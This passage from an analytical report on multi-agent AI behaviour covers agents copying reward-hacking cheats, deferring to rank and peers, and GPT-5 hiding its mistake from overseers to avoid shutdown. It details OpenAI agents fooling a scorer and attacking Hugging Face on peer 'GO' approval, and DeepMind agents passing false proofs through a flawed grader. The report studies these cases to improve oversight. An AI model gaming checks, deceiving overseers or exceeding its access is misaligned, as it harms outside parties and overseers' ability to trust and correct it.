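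Code doesn't always have so strong an effect, though. In Vaid's first experiment, a working cheat with no named author raised cheating among lone agents only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no difference. Agents copied a cheat more often when another agent had actually written it (48 of 84) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). Something about the form of the code evidently matters, but it is unclear what.

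Zhang's agents also knew from the start that the tests were contradictory. Without that knowledge, an agent might take a colleague's accepted code as a clue to what the puzzle required. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna. The difference in what the agents knew therefore explains part of the gap for some models.

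Zhang's instructions told agents never to treat a peer's behaviour as authorization. The benchmark's instructions had no such sentence, yet none of the 16 runs that combined them with an unpunished peer led to an edit. Only four of those runs used Sol, so the sentence may still have helped.

The most plausible reading is that hearing about a violation has little effect on these models, but seeing how to commit one in a system that rewards it has a large effect. Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would add a colleague's working cheat and an acceptance rule to Zhang's repair jobs and count every kind of cheating. The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, since agents in both broke rules when something that looked like official approval gave them an opportunity, whether a forged message or an automatic "accepted" label. An organisation should therefore be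 at least as careful about what its systems mark as approved as about what its agents tell one another.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found a similar difference between example and authority in an office task. Twelve models chose a supplier of printer toner. A state environmental rule required a certified supplier, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models, though some models rarely complied to begin with. A manager's permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty, although a manager cannot waive a state law.

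News of punishment had a much larger effect. When the penalty for breaking the rule was small, hearing that a peer had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. By contrast, 68% of Vaid's agents copied a cheat after reading about a penalty. Deterrence may work better when agents have an honest way to finish the job. The buyers could follow the rule by paying more, but Vaid's agents could not pass the faulty programming test honestly.

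No developer's models seem to reliably avoid copying bad examples. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave models code from an agent that had learned to cheat in training. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Vaid's results put the two developers in the opposite order, so a company should test the models it uses on its own kind of work.

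An agent can also leave a bad example in place without copying it. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes an informal trial of 200 runs with Claude models. No run copied an approved cheat in the project's code or history, but all 80 runs that had the old cheat in their code left it there. The next agent would have found it, and might run on a model more likely to copy it.

### Job titles

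An agent may also defer because of the sender's rank. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher, or a chief financial officer and an accountant. In some conversations one agent tried to change the other's mind, and in others it made a request that a model should refuse.

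Higher-ranking agents were slightly better at persuading other agents and at getting them to comply with unsafe requests. GPT-5 changed its position in 18.2% of conversations when the persuader had the higher rank and 15.7% when the persuader had the lower one. It complied with 7.4% of unsafe requests from superiors and 5.2% of those from subordinates. The largest gap in persuasion was 6.4 percentage points, for a smaller model, and larger models generally had smaller gaps. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* opened with the claim that AI agents "seem to obey authority", which is a strong summary of such small differences. Some of the unsafe requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke.

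The smallest gaps are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and human raters agreed with its verdicts only about four times in five. The comparison between ranks would still be fair if the judge made the same errors at both, but a model that gives weight to job titles might also do so when judging.

In the persuasion test, rank influenced belief even on questions where it carried no authority. A head teacher can decide a school's timetable but has no special authority on whether nuclear power is safe. Since anyone can type a title, the scheduling agent could likewise make its claims about Calloway a little more credible by signing its messages "Head of Client Relations".

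Vijjini and colleagues also told models not to show this bias. GPT-5's gap in persuasion shrank to 0.2 points, but the model then changed its mind in fewer than 2% of conversations, whatever the other agent's rank. An agent that nobody can persuade will also ignore a junior colleague who is right. Software might do better to hide the sender's title when an agent is judging a report, and to show a verified title when the agent has to decide whether an instruction is binding.

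### Agreeing in public

A model may side with its colleagues because it treats them as a source of information, which psychologists call *informational conformity*, or because it is trying to fit in, which they call *normative conformity*. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto et al. (2026) separated the two by asking whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. The model received a private preference for one fruit, heard that its colleagues preferred the other, and then voted.

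Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when a named ballot let everyone see their votes than when the ballot was secret. The named ballot gave them no new information about fruit. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to it, but switched much more often when the vote would count towards its performance review. To test informational conformity, the researchers told models that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its lighting and the colour of its walls. Five of the six models then followed the colleagues more often.

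Four models were also more likely to side with a speaker whom others had backed at past meetings. Three models were then more likely to follow a different speaker who wore a shirt of the same colour, one was less likely to, and two never switched.

These results show that the pressure exists but give little indication of how much harm it does. Giving way over a fruit bowl is harmless and may be simple politeness, so it doesn't follow that the same models would misstate a credit risk. Bito and colleagues repeated each prompt 120 times, but they ran three of the models at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Those repetitions are much weaker evidence than 120 separate cases would be.

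The distinction still matters when counting agents' opinions. If the finance agent endorses "Calloway is safe" because its colleagues have met the client, its vote at least reflects their evidence, but if it does so because they will see its vote, it may not be giving its own opinion. Sharing evidence can often break an information cascade, but it may not help with an agent that is only trying to fit in. A group could instead collect opinions privately and reveal them all at once after the vote. The controller could keep a record of who voted for what, as long as nobody rewards agents for agreeing.

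### False and incomplete reports

Anthropic also tested how well Claude models cope with a colleague that lies. A listening agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener had no warning that any of them might be unreliable. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the rate of lying increased, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%.

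A second test required agents to believe information that only one colleague had. Groups of four chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one member. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

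Making agents more sceptical would help with the lying scout but could make the second problem worse. Anthropic points out that trust has to depend on the circumstances. An agent can help by stating which facts only it has seen, so the listener can ask for the document itself.

The sender's honesty may also depend on who receives the report. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 played Alex, an AI team leader at an analytics firm. Alex had wrongly cleared a warning that would have prevented a failure, and an overseer was asking what had happened. If Alex admitted the mistake, the firm could shut it down or reduce its role. GPT-5 deceived the overseer in 94% of attempts when the overseer was another AI and in 56% when the overseer was human.

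Fear of detection is an unlikely explanation, because the instructions said that the overseer would accept the report without checking it. The presence of a human further up seemed to matter more. In another version, the overseer was always an AI, but a director who took no part in the review told Alex about the review. GPT-5 lied in 45 of 50 attempts when the director was an AI and in 29 of 50 when the director was human. When it lied to a human overseer, it left out its own part in the mistake, while about half of its lies to an AI overseer went further, for instance by making up a review.

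These results come from one model in two related scenarios. The second involved inflated performance figures and showed a similar pattern. Newer models recognised the scenarios as tests too often for their results to mean much, so the gap may be smaller or larger in the agents that companies use now. The gap is still a reason for caution in any system where agents report mainly to other agents, because the honesty that developers observe in conversations with people may not carry over.

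When the finance agent asks why the due dates moved, it could mention that the controller will read the answer. That might make the scheduling agent more honest, but GPT-5 still lied more than half the time with a human involved. The finance agent should also ask for something it can check, such as the sales manager's message agreeing to the extension, and confirm the agreement with the sales manager directly.

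## The norms OpenAI's agents made on their own message board

In the experiments on precedent and rank, researchers chose what each agent read about its colleagues, but nobody planned the messages that agents at OpenAI began exchanging in July 2026. Within days the agents had conventions for who owned what, who could object, and how to prove who had sent a message. They used these conventions while breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

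### An impossible test

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

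Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. In the first message on the board, an agent asked for help with a task of this kind.

The agents soon worked out how to obtain correct flags without using the specified flaw. OpenAI didn't check how they got each flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check this and reject flags obtained the wrong way. They set out to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

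Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasons comes from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents wrote before acting. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These AI readers made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the readers lied but could not rule it out. The counts of agents and messages are the most reliable findings because they come mostly from simple text searches, while the accounts of motives depend much more on the AI readers.

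OpenAI also set the period under investigation and could remove confidential details. It allowed only thirty passages of reasoning to be quoted verbatim, so the published account paraphrases many of the thoughts it includes. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

### Questions, replies and owners

Agents gave themselves names, often based on their task numbers. In a typical question, the agent named itself and the recipient, gave the time and specified where to reply. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. For the whole period, Wijk and colleagues counted about 19,000 questions and requests and 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, many of them replies. Only about 3,800 messages dealt with coordination, such as plans, claims of ownership and objections.

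In one exchange, an agent asked a second agent for a tool that the second agent appeared to have announced. The second agent replied that its tool was for a different program, but offered to review the first agent's work if it sent certain details. This reply served roughly the same purpose as FIPA's *refuse* message.

Some conventions spread because they were convenient. When the board became too long to read easily, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others adopted it. One agent copied the format within minutes of seeing a new mailbox. Following a peer's example was sensible here because any agent could see what problem a mailbox solved.

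Shared resources caused more friction. Agents assigned some of them an *owner*, the one agent that was supposed to make changes. They used *HOLD* to ask others to leave something alone or wait, *VETO* to object to a proposed action, *STOP* to tell an agent to break off, and *GO* to clear it to proceed. Ostrom's villages also had rules about who could use a shared resource, but unlike the villagers, who had a right to their pastures, the agents had no right to most of what they were sharing out.

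Nothing enforced a HOLD, so it worked only when other agents chose to respect it. One agent coordinating the attack asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step. OpenAI quotes another agent's reasoning: "Need respect JAN hold." But another agent discovered that somebody had changed a shared file despite its HOLD, so a job it had scheduled would run the wrong code. It decided to change the file back and post a veto. Another agent complained that a peer was blocking a shared queue and had "ignored our pause requests".

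An agent could also go wrong by relying on the conventions when nobody had invoked them. One agent had obtained access to a cloud computing account that belonged to somebody else. It noted that there was no HOLD and that nothing on the board prohibited using the account, and it apparently concluded that it was free to explore. It had used a rule for keeping agents out of one another's way as a test of what was allowed.

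### A countdown and a forty-second veto

The agents often treated silence as consent, which was more reasonable in some cases than in others. In one team, agent B owned a file that the others needed for their attempt to cheat. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy, but only B was supposed to write to that location, so D wondered, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?"

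D tested its copy and looked for a precedent. An earlier agent, C, had waited for a while in a similar emergency before acting, so D decided to do the same. It announced a countdown, received no veto and put its copy in place. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes.

In another case, an agent posted a higher-stakes proposal and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and when nobody answered, which Wijk and colleagues call predictable, it proceeded.

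Both agents announced a plan and waited for objections, but only D's wait gave it a good reason to proceed. The owner was missing, the team had accepted a similar takeover before, and B could presumably replace the file when it returned. Silence after only 40 seconds is almost no evidence of agreement. If the finance agent at the fit-out firm reads its messages every ten minutes and the scheduling agent proposes a ledger change at a random moment, the finance agent has about a 7% chance of opening the message within 40 seconds.

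A veto period therefore has to cover the longest gap between checks, plus time to look into the proposal. The proposal also has to reach somebody entitled to decide on it. D followed a fair procedure for managing a shared file, but the file was part of a plan to cheat, and none of the agents D consulted had the authority to approve that plan.

### Signed messages

Anyone could post on the board under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Another agent worried that a malicious agent could do the same deliberately.

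Some agents responded by digitally signing their messages. Each agent published one key next to its name and kept a matching key secret. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the published key. The first agent to sign a message announced that future GO messages would need a signature. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and posted 429 signed messages between them.

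A signature of this kind shows that two messages came from the same key holder, but not that the holder was entitled to the name or had the authority to give anyone instructions. In the scheme for agents with different owners, a signed credential passes on authority that the issuer already has, but the agents on the board had no such authority to pass on.

Signing can also make an order look more official than it is. One agent considered checking a message's signature, apparently didn't, and acted on the message. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorization. Even a genuine signature would only have identified the peer that gave the order.

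### Taking orders from a peer

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget of computing time. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the second agent began organising other agents into projects. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the second agent.

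No human had put the agent in charge. The other agents had reason to listen to it because it had good notes, plenty of time and a plan, but that didn't make its assignments binding. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may nevertheless have taken such assignments as instructions.

In a clearer case described by OpenAI, an agent considered running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated, reasoning that its task did not extend to an outside company. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent dropped its objection and wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no more right to attack Hugging Face than the first did, so its approval should have changed nothing. The deadline also left the first agent little time to notice this.

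Agents also pressured one another to give up their own tasks. Some experiments could reveal how the scorer worked but might crash the agent that ran them. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others that had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too early. One agent got permission to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath". Another promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The agent wrote that its gut said not to throw away its remaining budget, "yet continuity and fairness says go". Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

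Other agents weighed the risks differently. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared to run it on itself, then cancelled minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its own task seemed too high. But many agents did help others without getting anything obvious in return. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, and they didn't notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

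The arguments for sacrifice relied on a false belief. The recruiters told agents that seeing the flag early had ruined their chances, but those agents could still have passed because OpenAI did not check how they had obtained it. Agents did correct one another when they could observe the answer. For instance, after some reported counterexamples, others abandoned a theory about why their machines sometimes restarted. But no agent could see a score before finishing, so no counterexample to the belief about the scorer ever appeared. Their agreement on it added little evidence beyond the one paper they had read.

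### "Peers doing it"

One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but cited peer precedent as a reason to go on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The group's behaviour also fits the rapid spread that Wijk and colleagues describe. Participation in the attack was about 20% until an agent confirmed that one method worked, and then rose quickly to more than 90% of the agents already on the board. Vaid's agents had likewise copied a cheat once they could see it succeed.

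But agents can do the same thing without following one another if they all have the same reason to do it. Wijk and colleagues had AI readers label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
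| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, and nearly all thought the attack would help with the scorer. The group may have influenced agents more by shaping their beliefs than by giving orders. Agents repeatedly posted on the board that a correct flag was not enough, and an agent that believed this had its own reason to join the attack.

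In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have been unusually open to the idea that everyone else was cheating too. Nobody ran the same agents without a message board, so it's unknown how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

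### Agents that refused and a veto that held

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that stayed out entirely because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI says some agents "walked away" and quotes one: "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to.

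The most successful objection was to a plan to email a researcher. An agent had found a way to send mail from a system that other agents had broken into, and it considered politely asking the researcher for access to a private dataset. Unsure whether this was acceptable, it asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The first agent accepted this: "Clear VETO, do not email. Good."

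Wijk and colleagues think the agent that cast the veto probably took part in the attack. Its name, 38148C, matches that of the agent that had posted other people's Hugging Face credentials on the board. It apparently objected to deceiving a person but accepted an attack on a company's computers. The veto worked partly because the proposer had asked for one before acting and had itself named the ethical problem. An agent that wanted to stop the whole attack would have had to object to something that hundreds of others were already doing and had never put to a vote.

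OpenAI says that a few agents went beyond objecting and took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data, but it doesn't describe what they destroyed. These actions might have protected somebody's privacy, but the agents were damaging systems without authority and on their own judgement.

### Why nobody told a human

The AI readers searched all the transcripts for agents that tried or considered telling a human what was going on. They found between three and six that considered it, less than half a percent of the total, and none that did it. Wijk and colleagues give three reasons, which again come from an AI reader:

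- Some agents thought reporting was not their task. One wondered whether to report exposed credentials and decided that this was somebody else's job.
- Others saw no easy way to do it. One recognised a serious breach at Hugging Face and wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of these agents went on to look for a way.
- Some took the problem to the message board instead, as if it were a suitable authority. One found a private key in a log and asked the other agents to contain the leak urgently.

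The first reason resembles that of the doctors who kept quiet about an unfit colleague because they thought it was not their responsibility. The second is partly a fault in the test, because OpenAI gave the agents a task and tools but apparently no obvious person to tell. Agents do sometimes report cheating when they have a channel for it, as some did in a later trial with mathematics problems. The third is the most worrying, because an agent that takes its concern to the group may think it has escalated the problem when it has only told the agents causing it.

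A message to OpenAI might not have stopped the attack either. OpenAI says in its technical report that an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can halt a run, and agents need the same information if they are expected to report.

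### Did training as subagents teach deference?

OpenAI trains its models to divide a task among subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI thinks the models generalised from this training and began to collaborate through unapproved channels. Anderson reports that OpenAI also thinks the training was an important reason agents deferred to one another.

This is plausible because a subagent in training learns to get work done by carrying out another agent's assignments. Assignments on the message board looked much the same but came from peers. A model that recognises an instruction by its form, without checking the sender's authority, would tend to obey both kinds.

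The published evidence supports the first part of the explanation better than the second. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This suggests that training strengthened the habit of communicating, but it doesn't show that training made agents obey whoever wrote to them. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration could explain why agents accepted assignments, but they couldn't look into this under the terms of their investigation. A better test would compare two models that differed only in their subagent training and measure how often each accepted an assignment from a stranger.

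There were other causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models sometimes received rewards in training after getting around missing or broken tools. The same habit would have led agents with an impossible task to look for a workaround. The agents could also run for a very long time, and OpenAI found that those allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

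The agents also lacked some of the usual written norms, because OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions and safeguards that its customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Clear instructions seem to have made a large difference, whatever training had taught the models.

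Anderson notes that the problem may not be confined to OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated with other agents across separate test runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training. If it doesn't, the explanation would look weaker.

### A group that won't wait

One might hope to prevent such incidents by making sure that each agent accepts human correction. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that this may not be enough. They call an agent *corrigible* if it does at least as well, by its own estimate, to wait for human approval as to act at once or switch itself off:

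$$u(\text{wait}) \geq \max\{u(\text{act}),\,u(\text{off})\}$$

Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a human who knows the true value and allows only good actions, it gets +10 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 5. The agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to wait. That reason weakens if the human makes mistakes. When the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it waits only if

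$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. A confident agent with an unreliable overseer will go its own way.

A second agent can change the calculation. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for its government or switch off. Each cell of the table lists the first system's payoff, then the second's.

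| First system | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| Switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is corrigible on its own. The same is true of the second system when the first is off. If both wait, each gets 6, and neither would gain by acting instead. But if the second system acts, the first gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so it acts too. Both waiting and both acting are therefore *Nash equilibria*, situations in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting is at least as good as acting for every agent in every such equilibrium. This group is not corrigible, even though each system is on its own, because when both act, each would do worse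 by waiting.

Each system's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If it thinks the other will wait with probability $p$, waiting is worth $2+4p$ and acting is worth $3+p$, so waiting is better whenever $p$ is above one third. The systems can therefore both wait without being certain that the other will, but a rumour that the other is about to act could be enough to make both act.

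Agrawal and colleagues also prove that individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. They call this result "knife-edge" because it can fail once one action raises or lowers the value of the other. Agents that share files, credentials and discoveries will rarely meet this condition.

Anderson cites this work in discussing the Hugging Face attack, but it only loosely matches what happened there. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents were corrigible individually, and many were looking for ways to cheat before they met a peer. They were also helping one another, whereas the two countries' systems were rivals. The effect of expectations about what others will do still applies. An agent that sees hundreds of peers attacking may reason that holding back alone won't prevent anything, which is one way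 to read "peers doing it". Testing agents one at a time would not reveal how they respond to seeing their peers attack.

OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, and it is rewarding them for stopping when a task is broken. Teaching distrust needs some care, because a peer's objection can be a good reason to pause even when its approval is no reason to proceed. An agent that learned to ignore everything its peers told it would have ignored the veto on the email as well as the GO with its six-minute deadline.

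## Cheating and whistleblowing among 100 mathematics agents

None of OpenAI's agents told a human about the attack on Hugging Face. In a swarm that Google DeepMind ran on mathematics problems, by contrast, about a quarter of the agents protested when others began to cheat, and several complained to the organisers. Their protests failed, partly because nobody was reading the complaints.

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at DeepMind described the swarm in September 2026, in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate and had not planned to test whether they cheat.

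### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same core instructions but different mathematical personas. The technology site tbreak reports that the instructions presented them as peers at a scientific conference. Their task was to prove 71 conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The conjectures ranged from easy exercises and classical theorems to open questions, such as whether a Fermat number can have a repeated prime factor.

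The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added the file to the library for every agent to study. Agents could also send bug reports and grievances to a feedback channel, which they understood to reach the organisers.

The instructions forbade cheating and warned that "any attempt to bypass verification will be detected", but only the grader enforced the ban. The first agent whose proof the grader accepted got credit for the problem, which then left the pool permanently.

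### From 37 real proofs to 34 false ones

The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the swarm had properly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then worked around an ordinary bug that had made the grader misread its answer. It soon found a more serious flaw, which let an agent submit a valid proof of a trivial statement as if it proved the hard one. Prover-theta recorded the trick in its notes as a breakthrough worth keeping for future runs.

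Its false proofs went into the library automatically. Other agents searching it for good techniques worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, about one every 48 seconds. The real proofs had taken about 92 seconds each, though the hardest problems were presumably among those left.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups.

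| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule, used the cheat and shared it |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed the cheat |

Only 38 of the 100 agents learned of the cheat, and 14 of them used it. That is 37% of those who knew, so the headline figure of 14% understates how tempting the cheat was. Those 14 agents corrupted nearly half of the swarm's results, because a single false proof made a problem unavailable to every agent.

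Copies of one model can object to each other's conduct. The split among these agents is a little surprising, since they were all copies, but they had different personas and had seen different things by the time they found the cheat.

### Why five agents changed their minds

Prover-mu held back at first because it feared getting no credit. It then saw false proofs enter the library without consequence and wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". It was right, because the organisers had threatened a kind of detection they didn't have. Its behaviour also fits Vaid's finding that agents copy a cheat more readily once the system has marked it as accepted.

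Other agents turned to cheating in response to the race for credit. Prover-nu tried to compete "with math alone" until cheaters claimed problems ahead of it. Prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma", then cheated faster as the pool of problems shrank. An honest agent that needed half an hour for its next proof could not earn any credit after 12:15, because the pool was empty before it could finish.

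The two motives call for different remedies. Rejecting a few false proofs in public might have been enough for prover-mu, but prover-nu also needed the stolen problems back. The organisers could have addressed both motives by keeping credit provisional and each problem open until a slower, more thorough check. This analysis relies on the agents' own accounts of their motives, which may be incomplete.

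### What each protest could have stopped

Prover-beta audited the library, realised that the proofs were false and sent private messages to three other agents. "That's why you can't understand their math, there is no math!" it told them. A warning like this can stop a colleague from wasting time on a false proof or building on it. But three messages could do little to warn the whole swarm, and 62 agents never found out.

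Prover-rho tested the flaw on its own machine, declined to use it, reported it to the organisers and posted a public notice on the board. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the notice, in which Prover-rho named the trick and announced that "all problems have been solved". If that was accurate, the notice came too late to protect any problems or to help anyone claim credit in that run.

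An earlier notice would have carried more risk, because most of the swarm didn't know the trick existed and a post naming it would have shown them what to look for. Clark reports that the cheat later spread through messages between agents as well as through the library. But the exploiters were also sharing it, so the warnings may not have caused the spread through messages.

Vaid's experiments suggest that warnings do more good than harm if they come in time. In the networks of 256 agents, 12% were cheating after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. The warnings identified the faulty test without supplying a working cheat. Agents in a swarm like DeepMind's could likewise name the false files and repeat the rule on the public board, but send the method of cheating only to the organisers.

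Timing matters because a warning is less persuasive once the system has accepted the cheat. In another of Vaid's tests, an honest agent's note beside an accepted cheat reduced the number of agents that copied the cheat only from 81 to 78 out of 84. Vaid offers this as one reason DeepMind's whistleblowers failed. It may well explain why some agents kept cheating, but even a warning that persuaded every other agent would not have removed a false proof from the library or put a problem back in the pool.

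Prover-beta also went on strike, writing in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity was restored. A strike works when someone needs the labour and knows it is missing, but the organisers weren't watching, and the cheaters gained from having one fewer competitor. Prover-rho quit the simulation, which had the same effect and also removed an agent that understood the flaw. Refusing to take part kept both agents from adding to a corrupted result, but they could have refused and still stayed available to explain the problem.

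Several agents proposed repairs to the grader, such as checking that each proof establishes the original statement. That check would have blocked most of the false proofs if it had been applied within minutes. Two of these agents, prover-zeta and prover-iota, had used the cheat themselves. Participants in cheating can evidently provide useful reports, so a group that expels every cheater at once may lose some of its best information.

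Prover-phi asked the organisers to strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the pool. This was the most promising demand because the organisers had the authority to meet it and doing so would have undone most of the damage. Prover-phi also suspected that somebody had planted the open problems to test for cheating. The Next Web calls this guess correct, which seems to conflict with its report that nobody had set out to test for cheating. If many agents had the same suspicion, the 24% may be higher than the share who would protest during ordinary work.

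### A complaints channel with no reader

The agents complained in the feedback channel, but the researchers read the complaints only after the run. An organiser who checked the channel once an hour would have had at most a 45% chance of looking during the 27 minutes of the crisis. A rule that automatically paused new claims after several separate complaints would have been faster.

It can still be worth reading complaints late if the damage is reversible. The organisers could have struck out 34 proofs the next morning, although they could not have recovered the computing time honest agents had spent on problems that were no longer in the pool.

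A reporting channel that nobody reads can be worse than none, because an agent that has filed a complaint may stop looking for another way to raise the problem. Suppose the finance agent reports the altered Calloway due dates to a mailbox that the controller opens only on Fridays. The agent should treat the report as undelivered until somebody acknowledges it, and if nobody does, try the controller's deputy.

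Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose a ladder of this kind for reports about the company that makes or deploys an agent. The agent would first report to internal compliance staff, and could turn to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter was urgent or the internal report had no effect. Someone would check each report against the evidence and conceal the reporter's identity. They note that a 2019 EU directive already requires organisations to investigate reports from human whistleblowers and protect them from retaliation. DeepMind's agents had only the first step, an internal channel, and nobody was there to receive their reports.

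The term "whistleblower" fits these agents only loosely. Slavkovik and colleagues start from a definition in which a person with privileged access discloses an organisation's wrongdoing to an outside body that can correct it. Prover-beta's messages were warnings to fellow agents, the complaints were internal reports to the people running the task, and neither broke a duty of secrecy.

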